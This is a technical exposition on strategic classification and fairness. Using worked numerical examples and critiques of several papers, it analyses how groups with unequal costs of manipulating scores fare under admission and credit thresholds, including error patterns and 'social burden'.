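If A makes up 80% of applicants, the learner publishes σ_B only if wrongly rejecting someone is more than four times as bad as wrongly accepting someone. In an example from Hu and colleagues, it is twice as bad, the groups are equally large, and τ_B is 0.3. The learner publishes σ_B, here 0.55, and every error is an undeserved acceptance in A. If A made up 80% of applicants in this example, the learner would publish σ_A instead.

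Lenders usually have the opposite priority, since a bad loan tends to cost more than turning away a good customer. The UCI Machine Learning Repository's *Statlog (German Credit Data)* (1994), a common benchmark of 1,000 credit records, assigns a penalty of 5 to accepting a bad risk and 1 to rejecting a good one. *Surrogate Losses for Fairness-Aware Classification* (2026) uses a ratio of 4 to 1 on 150,000 consumer credit records. (It calls a missed defaulter a false negative because it tries to detect default. In this report, accepting a defaulter is a false positive.) Only 6.7% of these borrowers fell 90 days or more behind on their payments. A standard classifier trained with equal penalties failed to flag any of them, and one trained at 4 to 1 still missed 64%.

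A lender with these penalties facing the applicants in the running example would publish σ_A unless members of B outnumbered members of A by more than four or five to one. The creditworthy applicants it rejected to avoid defaults would all be members of B. These are predictions from the model, since neither source measures how borrowers manipulate their records. The 4 to 1 ratio of lenders' losses is also assumed rather than estimated.

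### When the best cut-off lies between the two ends

When scores are uniformly distributed and costs are linear, the slope of C(σ) is constant, so the learner chooses σ_A or σ_B. An intermediate threshold can be best if raising the threshold excludes mostly unqualified members of A at first and mostly qualified members of B later.

Suppose that A's original scores are concentrated at the bottom of the scale, with density 2(1 − x), and B's at the top, with density 2x. The groups are equally large, a false negative is 1.4 times as bad as a false positive, and the costs are still 3x and 4x. The first-order condition is

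1.4 × 2(σ − 1/4) = 2(1 − σ + 1/3)

which gives σ = 0.701. The left side rises with the cut-off and the right side falls, so the slope of C(σ) is negative below 0.701 and positive above it, and this is the minimum. The table gives the results for 3,000 applicants in each group, counting 1 for each false positive and 1.4 for each false negative.

| Cut-off | Wrongly accepted in A | Wrongly rejected in B | Total penalty |
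|---|---|---|---|
| 0.65 | 321 | 0 | 321 |
| 0.70 | 123 | 128 | 302 |
| 0.733 | 0 | 221 | 309 |

With these densities, the learner chooses an intermediate cut-off when the ratio of the penalties is between about 1.24 and 1.71. It chooses σ_A below that range and σ_B above it.

The example requires the group with lower manipulation costs to have lower original scores. If A is the richer group, the opposite is more likely, and exchanging the two densities changes the result. With density 2x in A and 2(1 − x) in B, each further rise in the cut-off excludes more members of A and fewer members of B than the last, so the slope of C(σ) falls as the cut-off rises. If a false negative is 0.65 times as bad as a false positive, the first-order condition holds at 0.694, which is the worst cut-off in the range. The learner does best at one end of the range, σ_B, and only slightly worse at the other, σ_A.

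Bong likewise notes that a zero slope is necessary for an optimum but doesn't guarantee one. A learner with a sample of original scores can avoid this problem by searching for the cut-off directly, as Bong's method does. The method calculates the highest score each person in the sample could reach given their manipulation costs. The number of errors changes only when the cut-off passes one of these scores, so the learner can try each one, along with a cut-off above them all, and keep the best.

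An intermediate cut-off can also be best with evenly spread scores, if the learner cares how bad each mistake is. So far, accepting an applicant who started at 0.39 has counted as much as accepting one who started at 0.30, although the former was nearly qualified. Bong instead weights each mistake by the harm that the programme does to someone who shouldn't have been in it, or by the benefit that someone misses by being left out. In the running example, the equivalent is to make the penalty for each error proportional to the applicant's distance from the true threshold. The learner's cost becomes, up to a constant factor,

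C(σ) = ½ × p_A × (σ_A − σ)² + ½ × p_B × (σ − σ_B)²

and the best cut-off is the average of the two group-optimal thresholds, weighted by group size:

σ = p_A × σ_A + p_B × σ_B

The cost-minimising threshold is 0.692 when the groups are equally large. If A makes up 80% of the 6,000 applicants, the threshold is 0.717, and the university wrongly rejects 80 members of B and wrongly admits 80 members of A. These 160 errors are more than the 100 it would make at 0.733, but they are less serious. At 0.733 the university rejects members of B with original scores as high as 0.48. With a slightly lower threshold, it admits the highest-scoring of them, and the only unqualified members of A it admits have original scores just below 0.4.

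Bong simulated the credit-building programme with three groups that made up 60%, 25% and 15% of the population. The largest group could manipulate the furthest, by 0.90 on a scale of expected benefit, and the others by 0.70 and 0.35 respectively. Over 200 runs, the common threshold with the highest total benefit averaged 0.773, close to the average of the three distances weighted by group size, 0.768. A threshold that aimed to exclude everyone the programme would harm averaged 0.901. It roughly doubled the benefit lost by people wrongly left out, mostly in the groups that could manipulate less.

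Offsetting the average amount of manipulation is also an obvious shortcut for a learner that doesn't consider groups. Diana and colleagues tested a shortcut of this kind on the records of 299 heart-failure patients, with simulated manipulation. When the smaller group could manipulate further, the error rate of the worse-served group reached about 2.2 times the rate under their own method. Offsetting the average can therefore serve a particular group poorly even when it is a good choice for the population as a whole.

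### What moving the cut-off cannot change

Penalties and group sizes determine how the errors divide between the groups, but A has an advantage at every undominated cut-off. If each group has 3,000 evenly spread applicants and the groups are equally qualified, A receives 250 more acceptances than B at every cut-off from 0.65 to 0.733. At σ_B, the university classifies everyone in B correctly, and all 250 extra acceptances go to unqualified members of A.

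A learner that raises its penalty for false negatives can therefore protect B from wrongful rejection, but A's undeserved acceptances remain. In the model these don't reduce B's acceptances, because the learner can accept any number of people. But a university may have a fixed number of places. If it has 3,600, exactly enough for everyone who is qualified, it has to publish a cut-off of 0.692 to fill them. It then admits 125 unqualified members of A and turns away 125 qualified members of B.

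## When the errors favour the lower-cost group, and when they do not

Hu and colleagues call this pattern of errors "inequality-reinforcing", because every mistake either gives a place to an unqualified member of A or denies one to a qualified member of B. The term describes the direction of the errors in a game that people play once. In the model, one year's admissions don't affect the next, so a degree doesn't lower the costs that a graduate's children will face. The result therefore doesn't show that inequality grows over time, though it may well grow through channels like this, and Hu and colleagues mention research on feedback loops in predictive policing.

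Even the conclusion about which group the errors favour assumes that candidates know the rule, that no fairness constraint binds the learner, and that the costs, true thresholds and scores meet the model's conditions.

### Several features

Each feature still runs from 0 to 1, and the costs are now linear. A member of group m incurs a cost of c_m,i for each unit she adds to feature i. Under the cost condition, no feature costs more to raise in A than in B. A person is qualified if a weighted sum of her original features reaches the true threshold.

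Suppose a university looks at a test score x₁ and a portfolio mark x₂, and an applicant is qualified if x₁ + x₂ ≥ 1. Raising the test score costs 2 per unit in group A and 4 in group B, while raising the portfolio mark costs 4 in both. Original test scores lie between 0.3 and 0.5, so applicants have room to raise them.

Acceptance is worth 1, so a member of A can raise her test score by up to 0.5, or her portfolio mark by up to 0.25, or mix the two. The points she can reach form a right-angled triangle with its corner at her original features. With more features, the triangle becomes a simplex, the equivalent shape in higher dimensions:

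x + Σ (tᵢ/cᵢ) eᵢ, where every tᵢ ≥ 0 and Σ tᵢ ≤ 1

Here tᵢ is the amount she spends on feature i, and eᵢ is a one-unit step in that feature. The triangle for a member of B has two sides of length 0.25, so it fits inside the triangle for a member of A with the same original features.

Suppose the university accepts anyone whose weighted total g₁y₁ + g₂y₂ is at least g₀. Lemma 1 in Hu and colleagues' paper shows that a candidate who manipulates will raise only the feature with the largest gᵢ/cᵢ, which is the increase in her total per unit of cost. (If several features tie, she can use any of them.) By spending 1, she can raise her total by at most that ratio. The university therefore accepts a member of group m if her original total is at least

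g₀ − max(gᵢ/c_m,i)

With equal weights, members of A can add 0.5 to their totals through the test, and members of B can add 0.25 through either feature. The group-optimal thresholds are 1.5 for A and 1.25 for B. At a cut-off of 1.4, members of A get in if their original total is at least 0.9, and members of B if theirs is at least 1.15, so the errors are the same as with a single score.

Theorem 1 makes this general. For each group, there is a rule that classifies all its members correctly, and every undominated rule avoids false negatives in A and false positives in B. Proposition 4 gives the learner's cost when such a rule uses a single weighted total:

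C_FN × P_B[qualified, with an original total below g₀ − max(gᵢ/c_B,i)] + C_FP × P_A[unqualified, with an original total of at least g₀ − max(gᵢ/c_A,i)]

The published formula leaves out the group shares p_A and p_B, which should multiply the two terms as they do with one score.

The proof also assumes that people can raise their scores without reaching the top of either scale. Suppose a member of A has a test score of 0.9 and a portfolio mark of 0.1, which makes her just qualified. She can raise her test score by only 0.1 before reaching the maximum of 1, at a cost of 0.2, and spend the remaining 0.8 on raising her portfolio mark by 0.2. Her total is then 1.3, so a cut-off of 1.5 would wrongly reject her, even though that cut-off is supposed to make no errors on A.

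### A university that uses one weighted total

Hu and colleagues prove that an undominated rule has no false negatives in A by taking a rule that has some and building a better one. The better rule accepts everyone who passes the old rule or A's perfect rule, so it accepts every qualified member of A. It adds no false positives, because no unqualified candidate from either group can pass A's perfect rule.

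However, the better rule admits candidates who fall in either of two half-spaces, which are regions on one side of a straight boundary. No single weighted total can reproduce this rule, so a university that has to rank everyone by one total can't use it.

Such a university may prefer a rule that breaks the pattern. Suppose it counts the portfolio double and accepts anyone with y₁ + 2y₂ ≥ 2.1. Members of A can now add 0.5 to their totals by gaming either feature, and members of B can add 0.5 by gaming the portfolio. The university therefore accepts anyone from either group whose original features satisfy x₁ + 2x₂ ≥ 1.6.

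This removes A's advantage, but the portfolio now counts for too much. An applicant with 0.48 on the test and 0.54 on the portfolio is qualified, yet the university rejects her because her original weighted total is 1.56. An applicant with 0.32 and 0.66 is unqualified but gets in with a total of 1.64. Both kinds of error occur in both groups, so A has false negatives and B has false positives.

Suppose 3,000 people apply from each group, with test scores spread evenly from 0.3 to 0.5 and portfolio marks from 0 to 1. If the university weights the test and portfolio equally, it makes at least 750 errors. If it gives the portfolio twice the weight of the test, it makes 150, with about 38 of each kind in each group. The best weighted total gives the portfolio 1.87 times the weight of the test and makes 144 errors, again of both kinds in both groups. Theorem 1 therefore doesn't hold for a university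 that must choose a single weighted total.

A university that can combine conditions will do better. It could accept anyone with a plain total of 1.5, along with anyone who has both a plain total of 1.25 and a weighted total of 2.1. This halves the errors to 75, all of them false positives in A or false negatives in B.

Combining conditions doesn't always restore the pattern. Hu and colleagues say that an analogous argument rules out false positives in B. The analogous rule would require candidates to pass both the old rule and B's perfect rule, but a qualified candidate may be able to pass either one alone but not both. The table shows an example in which raising the test score costs members of B 3 per unit instead of 4.

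| Group | Test score | Portfolio mark | Qualified? | Cost of raising the portfolio mark to 0.85 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| B | 0.40 | 0.60 | Yes | 1.00 |
| B | 0.30 | 0.68 | No | 0.68 |
| A | 0.36 | 0.57 | No | 1.12 |

No rule can accept only the qualified applicant, because the unqualified member of B can match her features if she raises her portfolio mark by 0.08 or more, and the member of A can match them if she raises it by less. A university that requires a portfolio mark of 0.85 accepts both members of B and rejects the member of A. This is its best choice if it puts a high priority on not rejecting qualified people and if applicants like the member of A are more common than applicants like the unqualified member of B. Its only errors are then false positives in B, so Theorem 1 is too strong even when the learner can use any rule.

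### When the higher-cost group has the higher true threshold

With a single score, the direction of the errors depends on the assumption that τ_B is no higher than τ_A. Suppose the costs are linear, with slopes a for A and b for B. The group-optimal thresholds are then

σ_A = τ_A + 1/a and σ_B = τ_B + 1/b

The errors reverse if σ_B is higher than σ_A, which happens when

τ_B − τ_A > 1/a − 1/b

In the running example, the slopes are 3 and 4, so the right-hand side is 0.083. Suppose τ_A is 0.4 and τ_B is 0.5. Then σ_A is 0.733 and σ_B is 0.75, and the undominated cut-offs lie between them. At a cut-off of 0.74, members of A get in if their original score is at least 0.407, and members of B if theirs is at least 0.49. With 3,000 evenly spread applicants in each group, the university wrongly rejects 20 members of A and wrongly accepts 30 members of B.

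Manipulation reduces this university's errors. If nobody could manipulate, any cut-off between 0.4 and 0.5 would produce 300 errors, all false negatives in A or false positives in B. A's lower manipulation cost offsets most of the difference between the true thresholds and leaves 50 errors. If τ_B were 0.483, the difference in costs would exactly offset the difference in true thresholds, and one cut-off would classify everyone correctly. If τ_B were between 0.4 and 0.483, the errors would favour A, but there would be fewer of them than if the true thresholds were equal.

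The true threshold could be higher for B if the same score predicted less success at university for B's members, perhaps because the university gave them less support. Errors that favour B would not mean that B's members had an easier time getting in. For example, at a cut-off of 0.74, an applicant with an original score of 0.45 gets in if she belongs to A but not if she belongs to B, and both decisions are correct because the true thresholds differ.

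### Very low costs and costs that change order

If A's manipulation cost is low enough, no cut-off can screen out all unqualified members of A. Suppose the true threshold is 0.4 for everyone and raising a score costs 1.5 per unit in A and 4 in B. Members of A can then raise their scores by up to 0.667, which would put σ_A at 1.067, above the maximum score of 1. Even with a cut-off of 1, the university wrongly accepts 200 members of A and wrongly rejects 1,050 members of B.

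If a false positive is more than 12.75 times as bad as a false negative, a learner will reject everybody to keep out those 200 people. Its errors then no longer favour A, since it rejects all 1,800 qualified applicants in each group. If B's manipulation cost is almost as low as A's, at 1.6 per unit, a cut-off of 1 lets in unqualified people from both groups, 200 from A and 75 from B.

The direction can also change if A has lower costs on one part of the scale and higher costs on another, because the errors favour the group that can raise its scores further from the true threshold. Suppose A's cost is 3 per unit up to a score of 0.5 and 6 per unit above it, while B's is 4 everywhere. With a true threshold of 0.3, σ_A is 0.567 and σ_B is 0.55, so the errors favour A. With a true threshold of 0.4, σ_A is 0.617 and σ_B is 0.65, so they favour B. At a cut-off of 0.63, the university then wrongly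 rejects 80 members of A and wrongly accepts 60 members of B.

Costs also vary within groups. If a fifth of B's members in the running example had the same costs as A's, a cut-off of 0.70 would let in 100 unqualified members of A and 20 of B, so the pattern would hold only on average.

### When a score only predicts qualification

Hu and colleagues assume that an original score determines whether someone is qualified. Real scores only indicate how likely someone is to succeed, and Milli and colleagues model this by giving each candidate a probability of being qualified.

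Suppose the probability equals the original score and the two kinds of error are equally bad. The university would want to accept everyone who started at 0.5 or above. Even if it could see original scores, it would make 1,500 errors among 6,000 evenly spread applicants, with 375 of each kind in each group.

Suppose the university sees only manipulated scores, and raising a score by x costs members of A 3x and members of B 4x. The university's best cut-off is then 0.792, which admits members of A with true scores of at least 0.458 and members of B with true scores of at least 0.542.

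| Group | False positives | False negatives |
|---|---|---|
| A | 440 | 315 |
| B | 315 | 440 |

Both groups now have both kinds of error, but A still has more undeserved acceptances and B has more undeserved rejections. The university makes only about 10 more errors than it would if it could see the original scores, because the applicants it treats differently by group all had original scores near 0.5, where either decision is wrong about half the time. Measuring accuracy alone would therefore barely reveal the problem, even though A gets 250 more places than B.

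### Costs the learner has to learn

A learner that misjudges the costs may publish a cut-off that it would never choose if it knew them. Suppose the university in the running example overestimates the costs, believing they are 4x in A and 5x in B. It will then choose a cut-off between 0.60 and 0.65. At 0.62, it wrongly accepts 340 members of A and 90 of B. If it instead underestimates the costs and publishes 0.80, it wrongly rejects 200 members of A and 450 of B.

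A keeps its advantage in both cases. However poor the learner's rule is, a member of A is accepted whenever a member of B with the same original score would be, because the member of A can raise her score by at least as much.

*Fundamental Bounds on Online Strategic Classification* (Ahmadi, Blum and Yang, 2024) uses this fact in a model of a learner that adjusts its rule as candidates arrive. Candidates manipulate by taking steps between sets of features. Each step costs 0.5 in A and 1 in B, so members of A will take up to two steps and members of B at most one. The learner knows these costs but must learn which rule on a finite list makes the fewest mistakes. It sees a candidate's group only after publishing its rule.

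The learner gives each rule on the list a weight and accepts a set of features if the rules in favour of it have more than a fairly small share of the total weight. When it wrongly accepts someone, it reduces the weight of every rule that would have accepted the features she presented. When it wrongly rejects someone, it reduces the weight of every rule that would have rejected everything within her reach. The expected number of mistakes is at most

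e × min{Δ + 1 + 1/p_B, Δ² + 2} × (ln N + OPT)

Here e is about 2.718, Δ is the largest number of single steps available from any one set of features, N is the number of rules on the list, and OPT is the expected number of mistakes the best rule on the list would make. If Δ is 10, the middle factor is 12 when everyone belongs to B, 16 when a fifth do and 102 when nobody does. The guarantee is weaker when more people can manipulate further, because wrongly rejecting one of them eliminates fewer rules.

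The model assigns each candidate to a group at random, independently of her features and qualification. Members of B therefore make up at least their population share of the people the learner wrongly rejects, a fact used in the proof of the bound. The bound limits only the total number of mistakes, not how they divide between the groups. It is also a multiple of the number of mistakes the best rule makes, so it doesn't guarantee that a learner can avoid the errors caused by unequal costs.

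Manipulation costs may also depend on the classification rule. *Robust Strategic Classification under Decision-Dependent Cost Uncertainty* (2026) models these costs as uncertain and dependent on the weights the learner gives to different features. On 10,000 simulated samples, a classifier that accounted for this dependence led to higher manipulation costs and was more accurate than one that ignored it.

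### When candidates can really improve

Suppose applicants can raise their scores only by learning the material. In the running example, the university can then publish 0.4 as its cut-off, because everyone who reaches that score is qualified. The university makes no errors and every place is deserved, but A still gets 250 more places than B because A's members can reach 0.4 from lower starting scores. Hu and colleagues warn that real improvement may be more troubling than gaming, since the resulting inequality can look justified.

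People can often choose between gaming and improving. In *Anticipating Gaming to Incentivize Improvement*, Alhanouti and Naghizadeh (2025) model a firm that sets a threshold for each group. People can game, improve or do nothing. Gaming and improvement each have a fixed cost and raise a person's score by a random amount. Improvement costs more, but it tends to raise the score further and makes the person qualified.

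People just below the threshold choose to game the classifier, because even a small increase will probably get them over the threshold. If the cost of improvement is low enough, those further down improve and those at the bottom do nothing. If it is too high, nobody improves. At intermediate costs, some people who are too far down for improvement to be worthwhile take a chance on gaming instead.

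Alhanouti and Naghizadeh prove that a firm that anticipates these responses sets a higher threshold than one that doesn't. As a result, fewer unqualified people get in by gaming, more qualified people have to game, and more people improve if improving is easy enough. The proof requires fairly strict conditions, such as symmetric score distributions and gaming that works equally well for qualified and unqualified people.

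The paper also reports simulations based on the FICO score distributions of four demographic groups. When most members of a group started out unqualified, anticipating applicants' responses raised the share of qualified people more among African American applicants than among white applicants. More of the unqualified African American applicants had scores too far below the threshold for gaming to help, so they had to improve. Every group had the same costs, 0.2 for gaming and 0.3 for improvement, and the paper leaves unequal costs to future work.

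Their formulas for how people respond apply to each group separately, so we can still use them to work out the effect of unequal costs. Suppose gaming raises a score by 0 to 0.4 and improvement raises it by 0.45 to 0.85, with every amount in each range equally likely. The firm uses a threshold of 0.8 for both groups, and each group has 3,000 unqualified people with scores spread evenly from 0 to 1.

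| | A | B |
|---|---|---|
| Cost of gaming | 0.1 | 0.3 |
| Cost of improvement | 0.5 | 0.7 |
| Distance below the threshold at which people game | up to 0.16 | up to 0.16 |
| Distance below the threshold at which people improve | 0.16 to 0.65 | 0.16 to 0.57 |
| Number who improve | 1,470 | 1,230 |
| Number who improve but still miss the threshold | 150 | 54 |

The groups game equally often, even though gaming costs B three times as much. Improving costs 0.4 more than gaming in both groups, and a person who could do either weighs that difference against the extra chance of acceptance. B is at a disadvantage because fewer of its members find improvement worthwhile. The errors, however, favour B, because A has almost three times as many people who became qualified and were still rejected. More members of A try to improve from a low starting point, and some of them are not accepted.

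If only gaming cost more for B, and improvement cost 0.5 in both groups, members of B would game only within 0.08 of the threshold. The number who improved would rise to 1,710, 240 more than in A. A higher cost of gaming can therefore lead more members of a group to improve, provided that improvement doesn't also cost them more.

Repeated tests can have a similar effect. Huang, Alkarmi and Liu (2026), in *Multi-Level Strategic Classification*, assume that gaming and improvement raise a score equally but that gaming costs less. Nobody would improve for a single test. If people move up and down through a series of levels, improvement has the advantage that some of the skill remains for the next test. Its effective cost per unit is

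(1 − weight on the next period × share of skill retained) × cost of improvement

Nobody improves if the effective cost of improvement is higher than their cost of gaming. Suppose improvement costs 3 per unit, people give the next period 0.9 of the weight they give the present one, and they retain 0.8 of their skill between periods. The effective cost is then 3 × (1 − 0.9 × 0.8) = 0.84. If gaming costs 0.8 in A and 1 in B, no series of levels will lead members of A to improve, but one might lead members of B to. But poverty may also force people to care more about the present. If members of B gave the next period a weight of only 0.7, their effective cost would be 1.32 and they wouldn't improve either.

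In *Revisiting Fairness Impossibility with Endogenous Behavior*, people decide whether to be qualified in the first place, for example by complying with a regulation. The learner sees only a noisy score. Someone complies if her cost is no more than

stakes × (chance of acceptance if she complies − chance of acceptance if she doesn't)

In this model, the learner can set the stakes, meaning how much acceptance is worth to a person, separately for each group. The error rates depend on the rule and on how noisy the scores are. Because the learner may use a different rule for each group, it can equalise the error rates however much the costs differ. Unequal costs instead affect how many people comply.

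In one of the paper's examples, costs are normally distributed with a standard deviation of 1, and the mean is 0 in A and 1 in B. People with negative costs would rather comply anyway. Without any reward, 50% of A and 16% of B comply. If the error rates and stakes are the same for both groups, B always complies less, and acceptance is weaker evidence of compliance in B than in A. The paper proves that unequal stakes can always close this gap, and that they are the only way to close it if B's costs are higher throughout the distribution. In the example, if complying raises the chance of acceptance by 0.5, acceptance must be worth 2 more to members of B than to members of A to close the gap.

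Equal stakes can equalise compliance if the groups' cost distributions cross. When A's costs have a standard deviation of 2 instead of 1, A has more people with very high costs than B does, and a large enough reward brings compliance to 84% in both groups. When costs have a mean of −1 and a standard deviation of 1 in A, and a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 2 in B, equal stakes can equalise compliance only by penalising it, which brings both groups down to 16%.

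## What qualified candidates pay to be accepted

With a cut-off of 0.65, the university in the running example accepts all 1,800 qualified applicants from group B and none of the unqualified ones. But 750 of those accepted started below 0.65 and had to raise their scores to get in, and those who started near 0.4 gave up almost as much as the place was worth to them. Counting errors misses this burden because all 750 acceptances were correct decisions.

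Milli and colleagues, whose paper appeared at about the same time as Hu and colleagues', proposed a measure of this cost. The social burden of a rule is the average cost that a qualified candidate would have to pay to be accepted:

burden(σ) = E[lowest cost of reaching an accepted score | qualified]

The burden includes a candidate who already meets the cut-off at a cost of 0. It also includes a candidate who gives up because the cost of reaching the cut-off is too high, and it counts her at that cost. The social gap is the burden in group B minus the burden in group A.

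### Burdens in the running example

Qualified applicants have original scores spread evenly from 0.4 to 1. A member of A who starts at x, below the cut-off, needs to spend 3(σ − x). Averaging over all the qualified members of A gives

burden_A(σ) = (1/0.6) × ∫ 3(σ − x) dx, from x = 0.4 to x = σ, which equals 2.5 × (σ − 0.4)²

For B, the 3 becomes a 4.

| Cut-off | Burden in A | Burden in B | Social gap |
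|---|---|---|---|
| 0.65 | 0.156 | 0.208 | 0.052 |
| 0.70 | 0.225 | 0.300 | 0.075 |
| 0.733 | 0.278 | 0.370 | 0.093 |

All three cut-offs produce 250 errors, but the highest imposes 78% more burden on each group than the lowest. With a higher cut-off, more people fall below it, and everyone below it has further to go to reach it. A university that cared about burden as well as errors would therefore choose the lowest, 0.65.

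With other cost functions, the university has to give up some accuracy to keep the burden low. When costs are 4x² in A and 6x² in B, the university prefers σ_A to σ_B because σ_A avoids 89 errors, but choosing σ_A raises the burden from 0.101 to 0.216 in A and from 0.151 to 0.324 in B.

We include costs that nobody incurs because counting only actual spending would make group B appear better off than A at the higher cut-offs. At a cut-off of 0.70, qualified members of A spend 0.225 on average and qualified members of B only 0.208, because 150 members of B have given up and spend nothing. At 0.733, average spending rises to 0.278 in A and stays at 0.208 in B, where 250 qualified people have given up.

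### Why accuracy and burden rise together

Milli and colleagues describe each candidate by her outcome likelihood, the probability that someone with her original features is qualified. They assume that costs are outcome-monotonic, meaning that moving to features with the same or a lower likelihood is free, while moving to a higher likelihood has a positive cost that rises with the target likelihood and falls with the starting one. As with Hardt and colleagues' separable costs, every rule then has the same effect as some threshold, here on the likelihood.

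If nobody manipulated, the most accurate threshold would be 0.5, because the learner should accept anyone who is more likely than not to be qualified. This threshold is called the non-strategic optimum. When candidates do manipulate, the most accurate threshold is the Stackelberg optimum, which is the highest likelihood that someone starting at 0.5 would manipulate to reach, if that value is on the scale.

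Theorem 3.1 concerns thresholds between the non-strategic optimum and the Stackelberg optimum. At the non-strategic optimum, candidates with likelihoods below 0.5 can gain acceptance through manipulation. As the learner raises the threshold, those with the lowest likelihoods are excluded first. Accuracy improves until the threshold reaches the Stackelberg optimum, because each excluded candidate is more likely to be unqualified than qualified. But some of them are qualified, and the higher threshold raises the cost of acceptance for them and every other qualified candidate below it, so burden rises along with accuracy.

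The running example doesn't fit this model. Everyone with a score above 0.4 is certain to be qualified, so raising a score from 0.5 to 0.7 wouldn't change the likelihood of being qualified and would have to cost nothing. Suppose instead that a candidate's likelihood of being qualified equals her original score, that scores are spread evenly from 0 to 1, and that raising a score costs every candidate 3 per unit.

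| Threshold | Accuracy | Social burden |
|---|---|---|
| 0.50 (non-strategic optimum) | 63.9% | 0.125 |
| 0.667 | 72.2% | 0.296 |
| 0.833 (Stackelberg optimum) | 75.0% | 0.579 |

Raising the threshold from 0.50 to 0.667 improves accuracy by 8.3 percentage points and adds 0.171 to the burden. A second increase of the same size improves accuracy by only 2.8 points and adds 0.282 to the burden. Near the Stackelberg optimum, the candidates who drop out are almost as likely to be qualified as not, so the learner gains little from excluding them. The burden keeps growing because more qualified people fall below the threshold.

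Milli and colleagues state the result too broadly in their abstract, where they say that any increase in the learner's utility raises the burden. A learner whose threshold is above the Stackelberg optimum can lower it and both increase its utility and reduce the burden. In this example, lowering the threshold from 0.9 to 0.833 would raise accuracy from 74.6% to 75.0% and reduce the burden from 0.729 to 0.579.

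How much accuracy is worth giving up depends on the setting. In one of the paper's examples, an aid organisation decides who gets help after a natural disaster. The qualified people are those in need, and they may find it very hard to change their features, so a high threshold would be cruel. But the organisation has limited resources, and at the non-strategic optimum some would go to people gaming the rule. Milli and colleagues recommend a threshold between that optimum and the high one.

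They also use Nash equilibria to argue for lower thresholds. In a Nash equilibrium, candidates respond as well as they can to the threshold, and the learner has no reason to change it after seeing the features they present. The threshold of 0.667 in the table gives a Nash equilibrium. The candidates who present exactly 0.667 started between 0.333 and 0.667, so half are qualified, and the learner would gain nothing by rejecting them. At any lower threshold, fewer than half of the candidates who present exactly the threshold would be qualified, so the learner would want to reject them.

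Lemma 3.2 shows that, if costs are continuous and every likelihood occurs in the population, the equilibrium thresholds form an interval with the Stackelberg optimum at the top. In the example, the interval runs from 0.667 to 0.833, and the burden at 0.667 is about half the burden at 0.833. If a learner started at 0.5 and raised its threshold slightly whenever most of the people at the threshold turned out to be unqualified, it would stop at 0.667. A learner that can commit to a threshold in advance and cares only about accuracy would still choose 0.833.

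### The gap when costs differ

Milli and colleagues assume that every change of features costs members of group B κ times what it costs members of group A, with κ above 1, and that qualified candidates in both groups have the same distribution of original features. Under these assumptions, the gap is never negative and never shrinks as the threshold rises (Theorem 4.2).

The proof is short. Take a qualified member of A and a qualified member of B with the same original features. Because all of B's costs are κ times A's, the cheapest way to be accepted is the same for both, and the member of B would pay κ times as much. This is true at every starting point, and the starting points have the same distribution in both groups, so

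burden_B(σ) = κ × burden_A(σ)

and therefore

gap(σ) = burden_B(σ) − burden_A(σ) = (κ − 1) × burden_A(σ)

Raising the threshold can't reduce anyone's cost of reaching it, so neither burden_A nor the gap falls as σ rises. In the running example, κ is 4/3, and the gap is a third of A's burden in every row of the table.

In an earlier version of the paper, Milli and colleagues required only that no change cost less in B than in A. That condition allows the gap between the groups' costs to shrink as the threshold rises. Suppose a climb of length d costs d² in A and d in B. Then a climb of 0.5 costs B's members 0.25 more than A's, but a climb of 0.9 costs them only 0.09 more. Strict proportionality isn't needed to prevent this. Under Hu and colleagues' cost condition, raising the cut-off adds at least as much to the cost for a member of B as for a member of A. If the qualified candidates have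 the same distribution in both groups, B's burden must therefore grow at least as fast as A's.

Milli and colleagues give two reasons to worry about a large gap. A qualified member of the higher-cost group may decide not to apply. If she is accepted, the cost may continue to hold her back, for example because she has student loans to repay. *Addressing Strategic Manipulation Disparities in Fair Classification* (2022) studies constraints that directly limit the gap.

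### The gap when features differ

The gap can be just as large when both groups have the same cost function. In Theorem 4.1, the groups differ instead in that qualified members of B tend to have lower outcome likelihoods. For any likelihood between 0 and 1, a larger share of B's qualified candidates than of A's falls below it.

One of the paper's examples is an employer that counts grammatical errors in job applications. Careless applicants make more errors, but so do careful non-native speakers. Qualified non-native speakers therefore look less promising than equally qualified native speakers, and would have to do more to reach the same threshold.

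The reason the gap grows is easiest to see when costs are linear. Let α be the cost per unit, and let F_m(x) be the share of group m's qualified candidates who start at or below x. Each small increase in the threshold costs α per unit to everyone below it, so

burden_m(σ) = α × ∫ F_m(x) dx, from x = 0 to x = σ

gap(σ) = α × ∫ [F_B(x) − F_A(x)] dx, from x = 0 to x = σ

The gap is the cost per unit multiplied by the area between the two cumulative distributions up to the threshold. Because F_B is above F_A throughout, this area grows as the threshold rises. For nonlinear costs, the theorem also requires that a slightly higher starting point reduce a candidate's cost by at least as much when the threshold is high as when it is low. Separable costs and costs that are convex in the distance climbed both satisfy this condition.

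Suppose that raising a score costs 3 per unit in both groups of the running example. Qualified members of A still have scores spread evenly from 0.4 to 1, but qualified members of B become steadily rarer as scores rise from 0.4 to 1. At a cut-off of 0.70, the burden is 0.225 in A and 0.375 in B. This gap of 0.15 is twice the gap that unequal costs produced. A gap in burden is therefore not evidence that the groups face different costs.

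The two disadvantages compound each other. If costs are linear, at α per unit in A and β per unit in B, then

gap(σ) = α × ∫ [F_B(x) − F_A(x)] dx + (β − α) × ∫ F_B(x) dx

Both terms grow with the threshold. With costs of 3 and 4 and the lower scores in B, the gap at a threshold of 0.70 is 0.275. This is more than 0.225, the sum of the gaps from scores alone (0.15) and costs alone (0.075), because members of B must raise their scores further, and each unit of increase also costs them more.

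A lower true threshold in B also widens the gap. If τ_B is 0.3 and scores are again spread evenly, the gap at 0.70 is 0.232 instead of 0.075. The additional qualified members of B all start below 0.4, so they must raise their scores the most.

### Credit scores of people who repaid

Milli and colleagues illustrated both theorems with a sample of 301,536 American credit scores from 2003, in the form prepared for *Equality of Opportunity in Supervised Learning* (2016). A person counts as having defaulted if she fell 90 days or more behind on any account in the following 18 to 24 months. Everyone else counts as having repaid, and therefore as qualified.

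This standard is strict because someone who would repay a new loan but falls behind on an old credit card counts as unqualified, and the burden leaves out her costs. According to *Equality of Opportunity in Supervised Learning*, 18% of people with a FICO score of 620, a common cut-off for prime-rate loans, default on some account, but their chance of defaulting on a new loan is only about 2%.

Among people who repaid, Black borrowers tended to have lower scores than white borrowers. For any given score, the share of repayers who scored at or below it was at least as large among Black borrowers as among white borrowers. *Fair Sequential Selection Using Supervised Learning Models* (2021) finds the same ordering in data on 133,165 white and 18,274 Black people. The original source of the data, the Federal Reserve's *Report to the Congress on Credit Scoring and Its Effects* (2007), gives average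 scores of 54.0 for white people and 25.6 for Black people on a scale from 0 to 100, but these averages include people who defaulted.

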